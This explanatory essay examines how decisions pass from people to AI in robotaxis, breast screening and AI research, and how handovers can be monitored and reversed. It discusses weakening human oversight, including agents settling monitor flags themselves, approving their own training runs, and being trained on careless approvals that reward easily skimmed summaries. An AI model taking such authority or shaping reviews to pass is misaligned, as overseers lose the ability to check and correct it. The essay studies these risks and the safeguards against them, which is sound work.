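Companies need separate permits from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to test self-driving cars with a safety driver, to test them without one, and to deploy them for public use. The DMV's powers overlap with those of the California Public Utilities Commission.

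Waymo, the largest operator, has offered rides without a driver in San Francisco since 2022 and in Los Angeles since 2024, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Waymo expands to Torrance, Manhattan Beach and other corners of L.A. County* (2026). As with the currency programs, growth came after permission. The company provided about 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 and more than 500,000 in 2026, according to UA.News' *Waymo opens robotaxi access to teens in six US cities*. If that took two years, weekly rides doubled about every seven months.

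The service also expands one area at a time. In the autumn of 2026 Waymo was operating in 15 American cities, and UA.News' *Waymo to expand US robotaxi areas by nearly 250 square miles* describes additions in five regions in a single week. Driverless taxis have been spreading across the country for years, but they became available to residents of Torrance on a single day.

The handover of driving to AI at Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, was reversed in a day. On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of one of Cruise's driverless cars. The car hit the pedestrian, trapped them underneath and dragged them 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

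Three weeks later, the California DMV suspended the company's permits for deployment and for testing without a driver, with immediate effect. *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) lists four grounds: the cars were not safe for the public, the company had misrepresented safety information, its testing put the public at unreasonable risk, and the danger required immediate action. The DMV accused Cruise of first providing an incomplete video of the collision, but the company replied that it had shared the material promptly, according to *Cruise shuts down self driving cars due to California safety concerns*.

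Cruise kept its permit to test with a safety driver. In the surgeon's five stages, the DMV moved the cars back from acting alone to acting subject to veto. The company then halted its robotaxis nationwide, including where California's regulators had no authority. General Motors stopped funding the business in December 2024, so the driverless service never resumed.

Every Cruise car ran the same software, so doubts about how one car had behaved in a collision applied to all of them and could stop the whole fleet. When a human taxi driver hits someone, the authorities can take away that driver's licence and leave the others on the road. The dispute over the video also raised doubts about the company.

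San Francisco had already asked the Public Utilities Commission to impose safety requirements before allowing driverless taxis to expand, according to the City Attorney's *City Attorney statement on DMV suspension of Cruise autonomous vehicles* (2023). The city could foresee the general risk, although nobody could have predicted the particular collision or its date.

Going back was also easy for passengers, who could take another taxi, drive or catch a bus. If Waymo had to stop tomorrow, more than 33,000 rides a week in the average city would need a driver. Cities could probably still absorb that, but it would be harder where most taxi drivers had left the trade.

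Waymo's record also shows how the choice of measure affects the case for taking decisions back. The number of crashes involving its taxis tripled in Los Angeles County in 2025, while the company reports fewer crashes per million miles in every year since 2023. A growing fleet can produce both trends. Of the county's crashes in 2026, about 80% caused no apparent injury and under 1% caused a suspected serious injury. Officials in San Diego have nevertheless asked the state for more say over where and when the taxis operate.

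### One radiologist or two

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, a breast X-ray. Most mammograms show no cancer, and there are too few radiologists, so software that could tell which images need only one reader could save a great deal of work.

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) in Malmö, Sweden, tested this by randomly assigning women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support (*Augmentation or erosion*). The software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10 (*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*). The software also supported the radiologists as they read (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

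The trial therefore handed over only part of the work. The software alone decided whether a woman's mammogram got a second reader, but it only advised on whether she might have cancer, and a radiologist looked at every image.

An interim analysis of 80,033 women found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI support and 5.1 without. This difference could have been chance (p = 0.052), and the researchers treated it only as evidence that detection had not fallen. In the later, clearer results, radiologists with AI support found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 without it, and did 44% less reading, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. That is roughly 1,120 readings per 1,000 women instead of 2,000.

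Some cancers found by screening would never have caused harm, so interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, are a better test of what the readers missed than the number of cancers found. The group screened with AI support had 12% fewer interval cancers. The reduction was not statistically significant, but the trial was designed to show that AI support was no worse, and it did. Sensitivity, the share of cancers that screening catches, was 6.7 percentage points higher with AI support, and 98.5% of women without cancer got a correct negative result in both groups.

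The AI support in the MASAI trial combined the scores with help in reading, so the trial cannot show how much each contributed. A hospital that adopted only the scores would be making a change that MASAI did not test.

When the vendor updates the software, the effect of the cut-off at 10 can change even though the written threshold stays the same. In Norwegian records, the version used in the trial gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that screening had found, and a newer version gave it to 93.5%. If a programme used the trial's rule and installed the update, the share of these cancers that went to a single reader would fall from 12.9% to 6.5%. That would be an improvement, but a worse update could just as easily raise the share, and either change could happen without any radiologist making a new decision.

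Health services have moved at different speeds. Copenhagen's public programme began giving low-risk mammograms to a single radiologist in 2021, before MASAI had reported. Germany has used AI in screening across the country but requires two independent radiologists, according to *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. European guidelines also recommend double reading, although some countries struggle to staff it, as *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias* points out. Where two human readers are required, even excellent software can't reduce their number until the rule changes, and the whole reduction would then be possible at once.

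A programme could return to double reading if it still had the radiologists. If it had let its staff shrink in line with the work, it would need about 79% more reading than the remaining staff could do. The radiologists would also need to still read well without help, and the Polish colonoscopy results give some reason to doubt that they would.

### Sudden stops and slow starts

These cases differ most in what happened at the moment of change.

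| Field | What moved to machines | How it spread | Sharpest change | Did people take it back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trading | When to trade, and at what price | Over years | Programs stopping together in 2010 | Briefly, at some firms |
| Aviation | The work of three crew members | Over decades | One job at a time, by aircraft type | No |
| Taxis | All of the driving | City by city | The suspension of Cruise | Yes, within a day |
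| Breast screening | Who gets a second reader | Programme by programme | A change in the reading rule | Possible, with enough radiologists |

When EBS admitted programs and California admitted driverless taxis, use grew over years because firms first had to build, buy and test systems. When California suspended Cruise, the cars stopped at once, because withdrawing a permit forces firms to stop, whereas granting one only allows them to hand over decisions. The sudden spike that Banerjee and Singh expect when a regulator approves a system therefore requires buyers who are ready and software that takes little time to install. Taxis and airliners did not meet these conditions, but screening could, since a hospital may already have the software and be waiting only for permission to drop the second reader.

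Incidents caused abrupt changes in both trading and driving, but the effects depended on whether there was a fallback. When Cruise stopped, passengers had other ways to travel. When the trading programs stopped, people could not take over the trading, and the stop itself did much of the damage. A pause is a safe response to a fault only if the work can wait or somebody else can do it. Trading in E-Mini contracts could pause for five seconds, but an airliner over the Atlantic has to keep flying, which is the best reason for keeping the second pilot.

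Certification slowed the changes that required it, especially in aviation, where a new arrangement must be shown to be as safe as one that is already very safe. Uneven performance also slowed handovers, even where no regulator was involved. In trading, for example, people kept most of the spread trades. Liability probably slows handovers too, but none of these records separates its effect from that of safety rules.

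### Which handovers get remembered

Famous cases probably make abrupt handovers look more common than they are. Suppose ten of 100 handovers were abrupt. If writers cover eight of those and only nine of the 90 gradual ones, nearly half of the cases in the literature will be abrupt. The crash and the Cruise suspension are well documented partly because they were dramatic enough to need an inquiry. A complete and quiet handover, like that of the lift, may drop out of the record altogether.

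All four fields also have regulators, detailed records and a long tradition of accident investigation, which is partly why permits play a large part in their history. By contrast, a marketing department doesn't need permission to give its work to software, and it leaves little evidence of when it did.

Older automation is also narrower than the general-purpose AI that companies now use. The software in MASAI only read mammograms, so a fault in it could not have disrupted other kinds of work. One general-purpose model may write code, plan research and answer customers in thousands of organisations, and a single fault, update or ban could affect them all on the same day. The fallback for one of those tasks may even be another copy of the same model. But an organisation can hand tasks to such a model in small steps, without waiting for new equipment such as a new type of aircraft. The older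 cases are therefore a better guide to what makes a handover sudden than to how often sudden handovers will happen.

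## How far the transition can be predicted

A sudden handover is easier to explain afterwards than to predict. Predicting one requires knowing whether a threshold exists, where it lies, and when conditions will reach it. In the hospital committee of nine, the voting rule puts the threshold at the fifth AI seat but doesn't determine when the hospital will fill that seat. For a profession that is losing skill, it is uncertain whether a threshold even exists.

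Ecologists have searched for thresholds for decades, with mixed results. According to *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026), most research on them relies on models, and an extensive meta-analysis of field data rarely detected threshold responses. Such responses may be more common than this suggests, because long, reliable records are scarce. However, *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* (O'Brien, Deb and colleagues, 2023) used long records of plant and animal plankton from nine lakes, and only four of the 18 series showed both an abrupt shift and signs of hysteresis, the combination that marks a tipping point. Several others shifted abruptly without signs of hysteresis. A jump in the use of AI would therefore be weak evidence that feedback had caused it.

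### Slow recovery as a warning

A system near a tipping point may recover more slowly from small disturbances, which researchers call critical slowing down. Suppose a ward normally sends a fifth of its scans to software. A temporary doctor sends far more for a week, and afterwards the share drifts back. If the share returns at rate λ, e^(−λ) of the disturbance remains after one time step, which is 37% when λ is 1 and 90% when λ is 0.1.

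Small disturbances constantly push the share of decisions made by AI away from its usual level, so an observer can estimate how quickly it recovers without waiting for a large one. If the disturbances have strength σ and the share recovers at rate λ, its variance is σ²/(2λ) and its autocorrelation, the correlation between one time step and the next, is e^(−λ). When λ falls from 1 to 0.1, the variance rises tenfold and the autocorrelation rises from 0.37 to 0.90. An observer can calculate both from a record of the share, without knowing what drives it.

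The signal tends to come late because λ shrinks with the square root of the remaining distance to the end of the low line in the earlier graph, where a stable state disappears. *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen, 2026) gives the formulas used in the table.

| Distance left to the tipping point | Recovery rate λ | Variance, compared with the start | Autocorrelation |
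|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1 | 1 | 0.37 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.4 | 0.49 |
| 25% | 0.50 | 2 | 0.61 |
| 10% | 0.32 | 3.2 | 0.73 |
| 1% | 0.10 | 10 | 0.90 |

Halfway to the tipping point, the variance has risen by only 40%, which a short record could easily produce by chance.

The signal is delayed further if an observer measures a mixture of the variable that is about to tip and a stable one, a case that Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen analyse. Suppose the first variable initially contributes 1 unit of variance and the second always contributes 9. When the first contribution has risen tenfold, the total has risen only from 10 to 19. An observer who attributes the total variance to the first variable will calculate that 28% of the distance to the tipping point is left, when the true figure is 1%. A hospital that tracks its overall error rate could make this mistake, since that rate also depends on staffing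 and on which patients arrive.

### False alarms and missed transitions

Much of the early support for these signals came from studies of ancient climates. In *Climate tipping as a noisy bifurcation* (2010), an analysis of sediment from the tropical Pacific gave an excellent prediction of the end of "greenhouse" Earth, about 34 million years ago, but the researchers already knew that the climate had tipped. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) warns that a choice of variable, filter and alarm level that fits past tipping points may still give false alarms or miss the next one.

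O'Brien and colleagues included many records of systems that did not tip, which are needed to find false alarms. Most indicators did no better than chance. A machine-learning model called EWSNet recognised 92% of the monthly series that were heading for a critical transition, but it also wrongly flagged 80% of those that weren't. When its training data were scaled differently, these figures fell to 12% and 23%.

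Even the 92% is less useful than it sounds. The study had 44 series that were heading for a transition and 242 that were not. At the first pair of rates, these would produce about 40 correct alarms and 194 false ones, so a series that raised an alarm would have a 17% chance of heading for a transition, compared with 15% across all the series.

Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, studied ten honeybee colonies in northern Italy. Five had heavy mite infestations and eventually collapsed; the other five were treated and survived. The researchers scored each early-warning indicator by how well it separated the two groups, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. In daily temperatures, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. The average temperature, which does not rely on the theory of critical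 slowing down, did slightly better at 0.57, and reached 0.66 with readings every 20 minutes.

They then set an alarm on falling average temperature at the level that best separated the groups. With daily data it went off in three of the five hives that collapsed and in all five that survived. With the more frequent readings it went off in all ten. (In the healthy hives the alarm tended to come closer to the autumn drop in temperature, which might help to tell them apart, but ten hives are too few to be sure.)

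Part of the trouble was that hive temperature was an unreliable proxy, since some hives stayed warm while their colonies shrank. The length of the record mattered too. In simulated colonies approaching a tipping point, a year of data never gave a lasting signal, and with much longer records the signal took about 1,600 days to appear. Few hospitals have 1,600 days of comparable records on any one AI system, because vendors update the software several times in that period.

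Even a clear warning signal would not show what kind of change is coming. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) reviews evidence that the same signals can precede changes that are neither abrupt nor hard to reverse. It also stresses that the signals indicate a loss of stability but not when a change will happen.

### Which mechanisms give a warning

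Park and colleagues suggest looking for these signals in measures of human skill, but their equations show why the signals may appear there too late. Near the independent state, where people are fully capable and delegate nothing, a small amount of delegation dies out at rate γ(1 − K), which falls to zero as AI capability K approaches 1. With their baseline γ of 0.5, the rate is 0.25 at K = 0.50, 0.075 at 0.85 and 0.05 at 0.90. Lost skill returns at about 0.05 whatever K is, so the slowest process in the system starts to slow further only above K ≈ 0.90. By then the simulated society has already lost most of its capability.

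The share of work that people delegate would be a better measure to watch, because its recovery slows more than threefold between K = 0.50 and K = 0.85. However, the recovery rate shows no distinctive change at 0.85. A society that starts on the wrong side of the basin boundary is also already moving away from independence, so there is no recovery to measure.

In Huang and Vishnoi's model, recorded performance can mislead because it combines the doctor's errors with the software's. Suppose the software has a skill of 0.8, while the doctor's skill falls from 0.7 to 0.6 and her unaided error rises from 0.09 to 0.16. If the share of decisions she delegates rises from 20% to 80%, the department's recorded error falls from 0.080 to 0.064, and the manager sees an improvement. If it rises only to 38%, the recorded error increases to 0.114 and the problem becomes visible. Her loss of skill stays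 hidden when delegation grows fast enough to offset it. Variance could also fall if the software is more consistent than the doctor, whereas the expected warning is a rise in variance.

The physics model of opinion contains a jump that comes without warning. Three-way influence has so little effect near an even split that the group returns to balance equally fast whether K, here the strength of that influence, is 1 or 2, and its fluctuations look the same. When K reaches 2.016, near-unanimity becomes the better-supported state, but the even split remains stable. Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes explain that recovery slows near the point where a state loses its stability, which need not be the point where another state becomes better supported.

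When K falls from 2.016, by contrast, the near-unanimous state loses its stability at 1.72, and a group that adjusts step by step recovers from small disturbances more and more slowly as K approaches that value. Pair influence also produces a warning sign, because an even split then recovers at rate 1 − J, which reaches zero when the pair coupling J reaches 1. Whether a group's opinions show warning signs before a jump therefore depends on how its members influence one another, which nobody has measured for people and AI systems.

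A transition that depends on a cost threshold has to be forecast differently. In the hospital that pays 100 a day for scheduling, software does none of the work until its cost falls below 100, so its share has no earlier fluctuations to analyse. The forecast depends instead on how far the cost is above 100 and how fast it is falling. If the software costs 150 today, its cost will reach 100 in just under four years if it falls by 10% a year, in about five and a half at 7%, and in two and a half at 15%. An outsider can follow the software's price but may not know how much the hospital adds for legal risk.

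| Mechanism | Does a threshold exist? | Where does it lie? | What to watch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Yes, by rule | The fifth of nine seats | Planned appointments |
| Cost | Yes, if the employer always picks the cheaper option | Where costs are equal, including risk | The cost gap |
| Three-way influence | In the model | K = 2.016, but nobody has measured K | Nothing useful in an undecided group |
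| Skill and reliance | Unproven | Differs from person to person | Unaided skill and the share delegated |
| Copying | Yes, in naming games | From 3% to over 63% of the group | The number of committed adopters |
| Official permission | Yes, once someone writes it | In the rule | The regulator's timetable |

The thresholds that people set themselves are the easiest to locate, but statistical methods cannot predict their dates from past records because the dates depend on decisions that people have not yet made.

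### Override rate, time to decide and scope

In the interview with RAND, Boudreaux proposes tracking three trends: how often people override AI recommendations, how much time and space they have to decide, and how many kinds of task an AI system has authority over. Institutions could start recording all three now, but any of these trends can look reassuring for a bad reason.

Suppose software gives wrong advice in 10% of cases and a surgeon catches 80% of the errors. She overrides it in 8% of cases, and 2% of patients get a wrong decision. A year later her override rate is 4%. This could mean that the software now errs in 5% of cases and she still catches 80% of the errors, so 1% of patients get a wrong decision. It could also mean that the software is unchanged and she now catches 40% of the errors, so 6% of patients get a wrong decision.

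Planting errors can help distinguish a careful surgeon from an inattentive one. Pistillo and colleagues propose measuring how many deliberately flawed proposals people reject, and they cite American airport security, which projects images of fictitious weapons onto screeners' X-ray feeds. The careful surgeon would still catch 80% of the planted errors, and the inattentive one 40%. A smaller decline takes longer to establish. With 20 planted errors a month, a surgeon who catches 80% on average will catch between 14 and 18 in most months, so a single month at 14 could be chance or a real fall to 70%. They also acknowledge that people may be more careful when they suspect a test, which would make the results too favourable.

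The average time for a decision can fall while people give more thought to the cases that need it. If a surgeon used to spend ten minutes on each of 100 cases, and now spends one minute on 90 routine ones and an hour on the other ten, her average drops to 6.9 minutes. A handover to AI can also be mistaken for faster human review. Pistillo and colleagues want AI companies to report how long people take to review and fix a problem that a monitor has flagged. Reviewers who handle 50 flags a week would need about two years for an incident that produced 5,000. A company could shorten that time by letting AI systems settle most of the flags, so the proposal separately counts the flags that AI resolves.

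Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic figure that Claude's sessions spend about 80% of their time waiting for a person. There is constant pressure to cut this waiting time.

Scope is hard to express as one number. Suppose a company has 100 lines of research with ten tasks each, and AI leads 26% of the tasks. If those tasks are scattered at random, there is almost no chance that AI leads every task in any line. If they are concentrated, AI could lead every task in 26 lines, and the company-wide figure would still be 26%. Pistillo and colleagues would flag such lines individually. They would also record how much computing power agents can use for experiments without asking, since an agent that may only speed up existing code has much less scope than one that can start its own training runs.

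None of these indicators has a known danger level. A hospital can learn from them that its surgeons are paying less attention than last year, but not how much further attention can fall before the change becomes hard to reverse. Boudreaux warns that there might be no clear, dramatic moment at which people lose control.

### Dates for automated AI research

The most prominent forecasts are about AI companies' own research. According to Pistillo and colleagues, these companies expect to finish handing this research over to AI between 2027 and 2028. AI agents would then develop their successors without human direction, execution, review or authorisation. For these dates, Pistillo and colleagues cite a May 2026 newsletter by Jack Clark of Anthropic and OpenAI's September account of its research.

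Pistillo and colleagues give no earlier estimates, so their dates can't show whether the expected moment is getting closer. The latest date would deserve little weight if companies had said "two years away" for several years running, and more if it had stayed the same as evidence accumulated. Comparing estimates over time also requires a fixed definition of an automated researcher, because a company can bring its date forward by counting a less independent system as one.

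The dates that companies give are also partly plans. A company that intends to build an automated researcher has inside knowledge and can direct money and staff towards meeting its date, but it also has reasons to sound confident.

Forecasts of AI capability can at least extrapolate from a trend. Pistillo and colleagues estimate that AI capabilities double roughly every four months. At that rate, systems 16 times as capable as today's on the same measure would take about 16 months to arrive, and systems 64 times as capable would take about 24. A fourfold error in estimating the capability needed for automated research would therefore change the forecast date by only about eight months, provided the trend holds and the measure captures what research requires.

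There is no comparable trend for authority. Pistillo and colleagues note that a complete handover requires agents to have both the ability and the permission to do the work, and that people have so far kept the go/no-go decisions. Two companies with the same model could give it that permission years apart. Anthropic is considering requiring human approval for certain decisions but has not said which. If it adopts such a requirement, it could have an automated researcher in 2028 and still have people decide whether to train and release each model.

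The transfer could also happen earlier than predicted. A company in a hurry might let agents approve training runs before the agents are good at judging them. The 2027 and 2028 dates are therefore better read as estimates of when companies will face the choice of whether to let agents make such decisions than of when they will have made that choice.

### What can upset a forecast

Chance events can push a system from one stable state into another while conditions stay the same. *Predicting tipping points* (2026) lists this among the ways a climate system could tip. If illness keeps half of a hospital's radiologists at home for two months, software may read most of the scans, and the radiologists who return may be less practised and more used to relying on it. No one could have predicted this change from the hospital's earlier records.

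Conditions may also change too fast for the statistics to work. Ditlevsen and Ditlevsen explain that the theory assumes disturbances fade much faster than conditions change. In Park and colleagues' equations, a loss of skill near the independent state takes about 20 steps to shrink by two-thirds, or around 200 days on the timescale that fits the colonoscopy results. If AI capabilities double every four months, the software will change substantially before the doctors recover from the first disturbance.

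Outsiders have less information than the AI companies they study, because the companies choose what to disclose. According to Pistillo and colleagues, even in METR's assessment of Anthropic, the most extensive so far, a planned check on how much computing power went to safety was dropped midway.

When institutions copy one another, how well a transition can be predicted depends partly on whose records are available. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* studies linked systems in which one tips and sets off another, and finds cases where the first shows warning signs and the second shows none. If small hospitals copy a large teaching hospital, their figures could look stable until the week they follow it. A health ministry with money to monitor only one hospital closely should probably choose the one the others copy.

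Official decisions can overturn any of these forecasts in a day, as the suspension of Cruise's permits did. Some of those decisions will be responses to warnings, which makes the warnings hard to evaluate. If a hospital sees signs of trouble, brings back regular practice without AI and never reaches a tipping point, its records may look like those of a hospital that was never in danger. To tell a successful warning from a false alarm, researchers would need to compare it with similar hospitals that saw the same signs and did nothing.

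## How systems can be designed for a controlled handover

A hospital can prepare for a threshold without knowing where it is. If it hands over decisions in steps it can undo and keeps staff who can still do the work, a wrong forecast does less harm.

### Steps up and steps down

Under staged autonomy, software gains authority over one kind of task at a time, and written conditions determine when that authority increases or decreases. *HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams of people and AI systems, has four tiers. Software must complete at least three work cycles in the first tier before it moves to the second, then five before the third and eight before the fourth. To move up, it must also keep its error rate below the tier's limit and make no critical errors, and the team must have enough people to check its work at the new tier. The software moves down immediately after a critical error,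 after two cycles in a row over the error limit, or when the team can no longer keep up with the checking. Any team member can trigger the move down without formal approval.

Other designs also promote agents slowly and demote them quickly. In *The Digital Apprentice* (2026), an agent has a separate level for each skill. It moves up only with evidence of competence and a recorded human authorisation, but moves down automatically when quality drops. *Soei* (2026), a design for coding agents, also lowers an agent's level if a model upgrade makes its test results worse, even if the agent had a good record with the previous version.

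*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for running computer networks, treats a pattern of human overrides as grounds for reviewing an AI system and possibly reducing its autonomy. That rule could restrict a system unnecessarily, since experienced users of Claude Code interrupt it more often even as they give it more freedom.

Evidence that supports handing over one step may also provide little support for handing over another. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that skill at analysis is not evidence of safe execution. For example, the fact that software measures a bulging aorta accurately doesn't justify letting it book the operating theatre.

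Numerical thresholds for giving an agent more autonomy are hard to justify. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses a proposal to promote an agent once people approve about 95% of its actions unchanged, and finds no measurement behind the figure. The approval rate also rises when reviewers stop reading, so if approvals and later reversals both rise, that is a reason not to promote the agent.

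Evidence about rare decisions also accumulates slowly. To be 95% confident that serious errors occur in fewer than 1% of cases, a hospital needs about 300 cases in a row without one. A centre that does 50 such repairs a year would need six years, and the vendor will have replaced the software several times by then. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* accepts that for some actions a local record can never justify more autonomy, however clean it is. A hospital that follows this advice gives up whatever benefit the software would have brought in those cases.

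### Separate points for handing over and taking back

Suppose a hospital's software misreads 5% of scans, and at that rate it does as well as the hospital's radiologists. Each month the hospital checks 100 of the software's readings, even while the radiologists are in charge and the software's readings don't count. In nine months out of ten, the number of errors will vary by chance between two and eight.

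A single cut-off at five errors makes control pass back and forth even though nothing has changed. The table compares this rule with two others that leave a gap between the cut-off for handing control over and the cut-off for taking it back.

| Software takes over at | People take back control at | Switches a year | Time under software | Chance that people take over in the first month if the error rate doubles |
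|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors or fewer | 6 or more | 5.7 | 62% | 94% |
| 2 or fewer | 9 or more | 1.0 | 65% | 68% |
| 1 or fewer | 6 or more | 0.8 | 9% | 94% |

Both gaps nearly end the needless switching. The gap in the second row makes the hospital slower to react when the software really gets worse. The gap in the third row keeps the fast reaction, but people do almost all the work even though the software is just as good. A hospital has to choose between these drawbacks, and the third row suits decisions where a late reaction would do serious harm.

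This is hysteresis, but a deliberate kind, and the hospital can move both switching points.

Mazzoni, Pellungrini and Guidotti (2024), in *Bridging the Gap in Hybrid Decision-Making Systems*, propose BRIDGET, a scheme in which a person and a model classify the same records. At first the person decides every case, while the model makes its own predictions and learns from her final decisions. The system prompts her to reconsider only when the two disagree and the model's prediction is well enough supported, given both their recent performance.

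The model takes command only if it has seen a set number of cases, its recent accuracy is above a threshold, and the person agrees. It then decides most cases, but it multiplies its confidence in each answer by its recent accuracy and hands the case to the person if the product is below a limit. With a confidence of 0.9, an accuracy of 0.8 and a limit of 0.75, the product is 0.72, so the person decides. To guard against over-reliance, the system also sends the person some randomly chosen cases in which the model is confident. The system warns the person if it has needed them too many times or if the model's accuracy falls below a threshold, and the person can then take back command.

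BRIDGET has some gaps that a hospital would have to fill. Mazzoni and colleagues don't specify that the accuracy needed to take command should be higher than the accuracy that triggers a warning, and using one number for both could bring back the constant switching. In the simple version they describe, the same limit also sets the rate of random checks. At 0.75, a quarter of the confident cases go to the person, but at 0.95 only one in twenty does, so raising the confidence required of the model reduces the checks on it. Accuracy here also means agreement with the person, so if her judgement gets worse while the model is in command, the measure of accuracy becomes less reliable too. The paper proposes the scheme but doesn't test it.

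*Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams* (Banik and Hovakimyan, 2026) derives the two switching points from the penalties for switching. In its model, each switch carries a penalty of *h* for the attention it takes from the person and a penalty of *a* for the automation, and the person's attempt to override the automation takes effect with probability *p*. A person in control hands over when the automation's expected advantage for the rest of the task reaches *h* + *a*. When the automation is in control, the person overrides it once her own advantage reaches *h*/*p*.

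With their values of h = 0.3, a = 0.2 and p = 0.7, she hands over control when the automation's advantage reaches 0.5 and takes it back when her own advantage reaches about 0.43. If p falls to 0.6, she waits until her advantage is 0.5. If p is lower still, the model no longer depends on her to override, and Banik and Hovakimyan recommend alerting her or making it easier to take over. A designer who counts on a human override therefore needs to know how often people use it.

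Banik and Hovakimyan tested the scheme on a simulated drone that descends for three seconds. It scored 40.5, where lower is better, compared with 43.2 when the simulated person always flew and 45.6 when the automation always did. They claim much larger improvements in their conclusion, but their results table contradicts this. A rule with one shared switching point did worst, at 55.3. They blame unnecessary switches, but that rule switched less than once per flight on average, while their scheme switched 1.8 times, so the rule's timing was probably the bigger problem. They fixed the simulated person's attentiveness in advance, so the result doesn't show how real operators would perform.

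All of these schemes depend on people learning of incidents quickly. Yan and colleagues note that incidents can otherwise accumulate before anyone takes over.

### Practice without AI

Taking back control is useful only if people can still do the work. The obvious safeguard is to require them to do some of it without AI. Park and colleagues claim that requiring this for 20% of tasks preserves 92% more capability, which is a relative increase, not the share of capability retained.

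In a simulated society with an AI capability of 0.90 and no practice rule, average human capability ends at 0.159. The AI in that baseline fails 5% of the time, which already forces a little practice. With 20% practice, average human capability ends at 0.305, which is 92% higher. But people start at about 0.8, so they still lose more than half of their capability and end below the 0.5 that Park and colleagues treat as resilient. With 40% practice, they end at 0.528.

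The printed equations are even less favourable. If a person must do a share m of the tasks herself and delegates the rest, her skill stays well above zero in the long run only if αm > β(1 − m), where α is the learning rate and β the forgetting rate. At the baseline rates of 0.05 and 0.03, m must exceed 37.5%. If she does only 20% herself, her skill eventually falls below 0.01. The simulation probably gives a better result because it stops after 200 steps and lets AI do only 70% of tasks. The formula also implies that no single quota suits every skill, since a skill that fades a tenth as fast as it builds would need only about 9%.

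As a precedent for a practice quota, Park and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's advice that pilots fly by hand more often when the workload is low. They offer no field trial of a quota, and they want randomised trials that vary access to AI and follow people's skills over time.

If the software is better than the doctor, having her practise on a scan without it puts that patient at a disadvantage. She could read the scan first and see the software's answer afterwards. The patient then still gets the benefit of both readings, although the hospital doesn't save her time on that scan. If the hospital picks the practice scans at random, her first readings also provide a measure of unaided skill, which most records lack.

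Huang and Vishnoi study a different remedy, in which people either adjust their reliance on the AI more slowly or cut it faster whenever they do better than the AI. Solving their equations for an AI of skill 0.5 gives the share of tasks above which a person ends up fully dependent under each approach.

| Her skill at the start | Default | Half as fast in both directions | Twice as fast when cutting back |
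|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 24% | 27% | 24% |
| 0.6 | 43% | 39% | 48% |
| 0.8 | 62% | 52% | 76% |

Slower adjustment gives novices more time to learn before their reliance grows, but it harms experts, who keep delegating for longer than they should. Huang and Vishnoi therefore recommend reducing delegation faster, which protects experts but does not help novices because it applies only to people who already outperform the AI. Novices, who are most at risk in this model, need required practice or some restriction on delegation.

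One such restriction is friction, a perceived penalty that Huang and Vishnoi add to every delegated task. An AI of skill 0.8 has an expected error of 0.04. With a penalty of 0.21, people treat its error as 0.25, the same as for an AI of skill 0.5. For a doctor of skill 0.6, this raises the tipping share from 5% to 43%. But her own expected error is 0.16, so for now her patients get worse readings whenever the friction stops her from using the software. Nobody knows how much friction a real hospital would need.

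### Approvals that require thought

Friction can also make people think before they approve. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing AI agents weakens the abilities people need to do it well, and lists ways for designers to counter this. A person could record her own decision before she sees the agent's. At high-stakes moments, the interface could prompt her to say what evidence would change her mind, or what assumption her approval rests on. It could also present several options instead of one to accept or reject.

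Recording a person's decision before they see the software's recommendation helps because it keeps the two judgements independent. Suppose a surgeon and her software each choose correctly between surgery and waiting in 90% of cases, and their errors are unrelated. If she always adopts the software's recommendation, 10% of patients get the wrong decision. If she records her own decision first, the two disagree in 18% of cases and are both wrong in 1%. If a closer look then settles 80% of the disagreements correctly, only 4.6% of patients get the wrong decision. If it settles only half of them correctly, the figure is 10%, the same as if she had always followed the software.

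Mitchell and colleagues also propose checking the reviewers. If review times fall while the approval rate stays the same, reviewers may be paying less attention. A reviewer who misses planted errors could get a break, a different task or retraining. They admit that this is workplace surveillance, that managers could use the data for other purposes, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without reviewing carefully. Requiring a written reason doesn't guarantee careful review either, since a tired surgeon could paste in the same sentence every time or ask a chatbot for one.

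If developers train agents on what people approve, careless approvals could reward confident summaries that are easy to skim. Reviewers would then check later work even less carefully.

Their paper argues a position and does not test whether these prompts reduce over-reliance. Over-reliance fell somewhat when the puzzle experiment combined payment with feedback and when the film quiz reminded people of the stakes, but neither experiment asked people for reasons. Mitchell and colleagues also mention early evidence that users may dislike systems that reduce over-reliance, so a vendor that sells to users has a motive to leave the prompts out.

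Testing an approval mechanism doesn't show how well people judge the requests they approve. In *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (2026), an approval gate for robots blocked every high-risk request that lacked approval, but the experiment generated the approvals at random. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) recommends measuring what reviewers detect, how long they take, their workload and how well they recover from errors. It also notes that someone who approves a general plan can't catch a mistake in its details. A hospital could test a prompt for its surgeons by planting errors in cases, showing the prompt in a random half of them, and comparing how many errors the surgeons catch with and without it.

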